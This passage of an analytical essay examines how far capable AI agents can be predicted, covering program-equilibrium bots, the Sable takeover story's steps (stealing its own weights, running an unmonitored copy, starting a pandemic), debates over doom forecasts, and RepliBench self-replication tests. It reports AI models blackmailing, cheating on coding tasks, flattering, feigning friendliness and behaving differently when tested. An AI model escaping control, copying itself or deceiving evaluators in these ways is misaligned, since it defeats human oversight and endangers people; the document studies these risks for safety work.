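A program that acts because its search has failed is harder to predict. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of AntiBot, which searches up to a limit for a proof that it will defect and cooperates if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. No such proof can therefore exist within AntiBot's limit, and AntiBot defects. A predictor with a higher limit can prove that it will defect. An agent that tries to do the opposite of what anyone predicts can defeat only the predictions it can find.

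FairBot can have the same difficulty with a program that will cooperate, for example one that cooperates only because its search for a reason to defect fails. To predict this, FairBot has to prove that the search fails, and the proof may be too long for FairBot to find. For one such opponent, Duclaux and colleagues could show only that the result depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

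Prediction by proof also requires access to the code that determines the other program's action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make their programs defect without changing what the other program sees, the stable outcomes in which neither player randomizes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

They also simulated eight programs with partial information about their opponents. In one set of simulations, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. Full cooperation was stable when the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but not at 47%. Programs that required certainty needed complete information.

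A program can also cooperate without being certain what its opponent will do. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at least 0.5 and the search limit is high enough, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 98% when q is 0.99. For cases where no proof is available yet, Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved statements and updates them as new proofs come in.

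Barasz and colleagues present their results as showing that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. They don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations.

### When the exact action matters

A coarse forecast is enough if the predictor can use what all the good policies share. The thief doesn't know which road the robot will take, but can wait at the charger and meet it every time. The robot then gets 93 points, the same as if the thief always knew its road in advance. If a guard protects the charger, the thief has to pick a road, and knowing that the robot will take one of the two is no longer enough.

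Choosing a code for a safe is a more extreme case. A million six-digit codes work equally well for the owner. A burglar can be sure that the owner will choose one of them, but can't open the safe without knowing which. As with the first square in tic-tac-toe, the goal doesn't determine the choice, so facts about the owner, such as a birthday, would be more useful to the burglar.

The exact action can matter even when both parties want the forecast to succeed. Suppose two robots meet on a narrow path and will collide unless both keep left or both keep right. Each knows that the other wants to avoid a collision, but can't work out from this which side to take. Barasz and colleagues found that programs like FairBot have the same problem in games with more than one good outcome for both players. Proofs about each other can lead the programs to look for an outcome that suits both, but don't determine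 which one to choose. A rule such as "keep left" solves the robots' problem because keeping left is no worse for either of them than keeping right.

Announcing a prediction doesn't always help. Barasz and colleagues also mention three programs that must divide a prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split. Whatever division someone predicts, two of the three could do better by agreeing on a different one. If the prediction is an equal split, for example, two of them can agree to take half each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them 60% and keep 40%, which would leave both better off.

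## What safety work can do with such forecasts

It is fairly safe to predict that a very capable AI will get what it aims at, but this prediction does not specify how, when or with what warning signs. A forecast detailed enough to help people prepare usually describes something that only some good policies do, so the AI may well do something else.

### One forecast at three levels of detail

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book includes a long story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the story's steps. The last row below includes some of those steps, and the other rows state the same forecast more vaguely.

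| Forecast | What a defender could do with it |
|---|---|
| The AI gets what it aims at | Not build it, or make sure of its goal |
| The AI gathers resources and stops people from interfering | Limit and watch its money, computing power and access |
| The AI steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy, gets into biology labs and starts a pandemic | Tighten security around the weights and the labs |

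The vaguest forecast fails only if the AI is bad at reaching its goal. The forecast about resources also fails if the goal is modest, or if the AI can reach it without interfering with anyone. The Sable version is correct only if every step happens as described. Even if each of its four steps had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have only a 41% chance.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares argue the outcome is predictable even though the course isn't. Their story shows one way it might happen, and their argument doesn't rely on its details. The details are still useful because each obstacle Sable gets past is a place where people might have stopped it. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies would make the weights harder to steal, and better security at biology labs would make a pandemic harder to start.

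But an agent that finds one way blocked can take another. The delivery robot loses 1 point if the north road is closed and 30 if the charger is closed. Safeguards do the most good where the agent has no good substitute, so the number of points it would lose without a feature is also a guide to what is worth guarding, though nobody knows the equivalent losses for an AI takeover.

A forecast can also contain much less than it seems to. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof is certain, but it rules out almost nothing for AI, because an algorithm could still beat every human in every situation that humans will ever meet.

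Specific forecasts fail more often, but they can be more useful. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers judge 172 statements that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 about the world of 2009. The volunteers rated the statements "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, which the researchers found impressive because many were quite specific. A review that Kurzweil commissioned gave a score of 102 out of 108.

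### Can anyone test the forecast early?

In an essay on AGI ruin for MIRI, Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to a four-hour interview in which Yudkowsky was repeatedly asked to predict what would happen along the way. Rabuck thinks the interviewer didn't get these predictions because Yudkowsky believes most paths lead to the same end, and working out that end doesn't reveal which path the world will take.

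Rabuck adds that the interviewer saw extinction as a chain of events that fails if any link breaks, while Yudkowsky saw survival as such a chain. Bensinger likes this framing but doesn't think it settles anything, since NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once.

Changing Lanes sides with the interviewer and lists five conditions that the book's argument requires: AI develops preferences, those preferences conflict with human values, the AI tries to eliminate humanity, it succeeds, and people are unable to learn from trial and error. If each condition had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 59% likely. That would be terrifying, but it is far below the 99.5% chance of dying because of AI that, according to Kraus, Yudkowsky once gave a journalist.

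In a written debate in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful advance predictions from expected utility theory, the theory behind such confidence. Yudkowsky answered that people usually already knew from common sense what the theory predicts. For example, it implies that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He did offer one prediction about AI, which was that a large network trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood, and divide its resources between plans accordingly.

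Ngo wanted predictions that had already come true, because people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans. He said that someone lost in a forest still has to guess which way is north, but agreed that they shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a map. Ngo thought the theory's failure to predict anything new about these examples was worse because there were so few of them.

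They also discussed a case where the path had surprised Yudkowsky. In 2008 he had argued with Robin Hanson about AI that repeatedly improves itself. AI instead advanced quickly because developers trained it with far more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument had been right but about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make it irrelevant, and that this assumption had been false. Something else could also make the argument about convergent goals irrelevant, even if every step in it is valid.

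In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a test on which they disagreed. Ngo suggested giving people of low academic ability an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He wouldn't have accepted a well-reviewed scientific paper by an AI as a test either, because he didn't trust the reviewers. When asked whether he had made predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI could do before reaching general intelligence, he couldn't think of any in particular and said his model wasn't supposed to make them.

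### The charge of inconsistency

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company and so have a stake in the answer, make a similar complaint about the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do list evidence from current models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are rare and very human, and so fit a theory of humanlike AI better than a theory of alien AI.

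They also object that the book dismisses good behaviour as weak evidence. That dismissal may be fair. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be friendly or pretending to be, and that it behaves well in 95% of tests if it is friendly and 90% if it is pretending. One good result raises the chance that it is friendly from 50% to only 51%, while one bad result lowers it to 33%. But fifty good results in a row would raise the chance to 94% if the tests were independent. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that they are, since an AI trained to seem friendly could pass all fifty for the same reason.

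Another objection, from a reader of the Changing Lanes review, is that the book contradicts itself by calling a mature AI's preferences both "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Predicting human extinction, as the book does, is consistent with not knowing what goal an AI will have. Someone who can't predict the winning lottery number can still be confident that it won't be theirs, and the visitor in *Belief in Intelligence* could predict arriving at the airport without knowing the turns. But neither comparison shows that the book is right. The lottery comparison works only if training is about as unlikely to produce acceptable preferences as a draw is to produce a given ticket, which is what the dispute over counting arguments was about. The visitor could predict the arrival because the friend who was driving was aiming for the airport.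 In the book, extinction is a side effect of some unknown goal, so the forecast needs a separate argument that most such goals lead to extinction. The comparison with Stockfish has the same gap, because Stockfish's wins are predictable only given that it aims to win.

Yudkowsky has also taken the other side of this dispute. He once asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years, and took their hesitation as a sign that they had no real model. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* that long-term forecasts needn't depend on short-term ones. One reader compared this to predicting the climate without being able to predict the weather. Another answered that a model is only as strong as what it rules out. He was suspicious of any forecast of distant AGI that didn't change after impressive advances.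 Forecasts of doom should likewise rule out some outcomes and change when AI develops in ways that bear on them.

### What to look for in the meantime

An observation before the end counts as evidence only if the two sides expect different things. Several claims in the argument do allow this.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI steers by consequences | Its choices change when only the consequences change | Its choices stay the same |
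| AI passes quickly through the human level in science | It goes from matching experts to far surpassing them within months | It stays near their level for years |
| Safety methods stop working once AI is powerful enough | Methods that worked on one generation suddenly fail on the next | Developers keep fixing problems as abilities grow |
| AI has little effect on GDP until it can bypass the human economy | Growth stays ordinary as AI improves | AI that still depends on people speeds up growth a lot |

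Bensinger made the claim about science, and Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected the one about GDP to hold. The claim about safety methods is the hardest to test safely. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI weak enough to study differs too much from one that could kill everyone, so years of success with the weaker AI would reassure them very little. Kraus doesn't see why they expect such a sharp difference, and Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers kept finding and patching problems.

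The claim about consequences has already changed one critic's mind a little. The Changing Lanes reviewer had argued that the book never shows why AI would want anything, then added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. When the models had learned that a negative grade would get the author "punished", about 74% of their grades were positive. When a positive grade would get the author punished, only 3% were positive. The reviewer called this a gesture towards a goal. The result is evidence that the models consider consequences, but it isn't evidence that their goals are alien, because a kind person might grade the same way.

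Matching a detail of the story isn't enough to support the book's conclusion. Sable is brilliant at mathematics by the time its training ends, but many people who reject that conclusion also expect AI to become very good at mathematics.

### Omohundro's drives as warnings

Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's thesis about AI drives into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, which they consider nearly certain, is that an AI of a generic design could develop the drives. The strong claim, that such an AI very probably would develop them, needs several more assumptions.

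Humans are a problem for the strong claim, because many people turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. Anyone defending the claim has to explain why a superintelligent AI would differ from these people, or why they would change if they became superintelligent. Omohundro also expects AI systems to turn themselves into expected utility maximizers to avoid being exploited. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that an agent would lose much to exploitation, and point out that it might fear the change would permanently erase values it cares about. Even an AI that seeks resources is dangerous only if it is willing to harm people to get them, and they find that willingness plausible but unproven.

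Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's predictions work much better as warnings of what could happen than as statements of what must happen. A warning is enough reason for a designer to check for the drives. They also compare the theory to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified people but still help economists. A designer who thinks a particular AI is safe can explain exactly how it differs from Omohundro's simplified agent, and others can then check the explanation. They advise against trusting quick rebuttals, because critics had repeatedly proposed easy fixes that turned out to have flaws.

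### Testing for abilities that many plans need

A tester doesn't have to know how an AI would cause a harm if every way of causing it requires the same ability. For example, if every route to some disaster requires the AI to obtain its own computing power, then an AI that can't do so can't cause the disaster, even by a route nobody has imagined. Attainable utility preservation also doesn't require a list of forbidden actions.

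RepliBench, which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself. Its 86 tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, installing the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This threshold is low, because a success rate of 7% per attempt is enough to meet it if the attempts are independent. The models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably, and the researchers concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

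In December 2025, the institute reported that two newer models had success rates above 60% on its self-replication tests, but it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. An AI has to get through every stage to replicate, and four stages at 60% each would give only a 13% chance overall. That reasoning becomes less reassuring as the rates rise, or if the AI can keep trying.

These tests would miss an AI that has no need to copy itself, such as one a company already runs on thousands of its own computers and trusts with important work. They measure ability rather than inclination, so they can't distinguish a model that would take resources without permission, as some agents have, from one that would ask first. A low score might also mean the testers gave the model poor tools, or that it recognized the test and behaved differently.

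AI companies' safety frameworks use the results of tests like these to decide when to add protections. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has thresholds for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them seriously undermine human control.

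Thresholds partly make up for the lack of a date in a coarse forecast, because the company only has to notice when a model reaches a threshold. But the company has to test often enough, and a model's abilities can grow after the test if users give it better tools. Thresholds also cover only the dangers someone chose to measure. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed self-replication as a subject for research but gave it no threshold, so a model could have become good at it without that triggering any protections.
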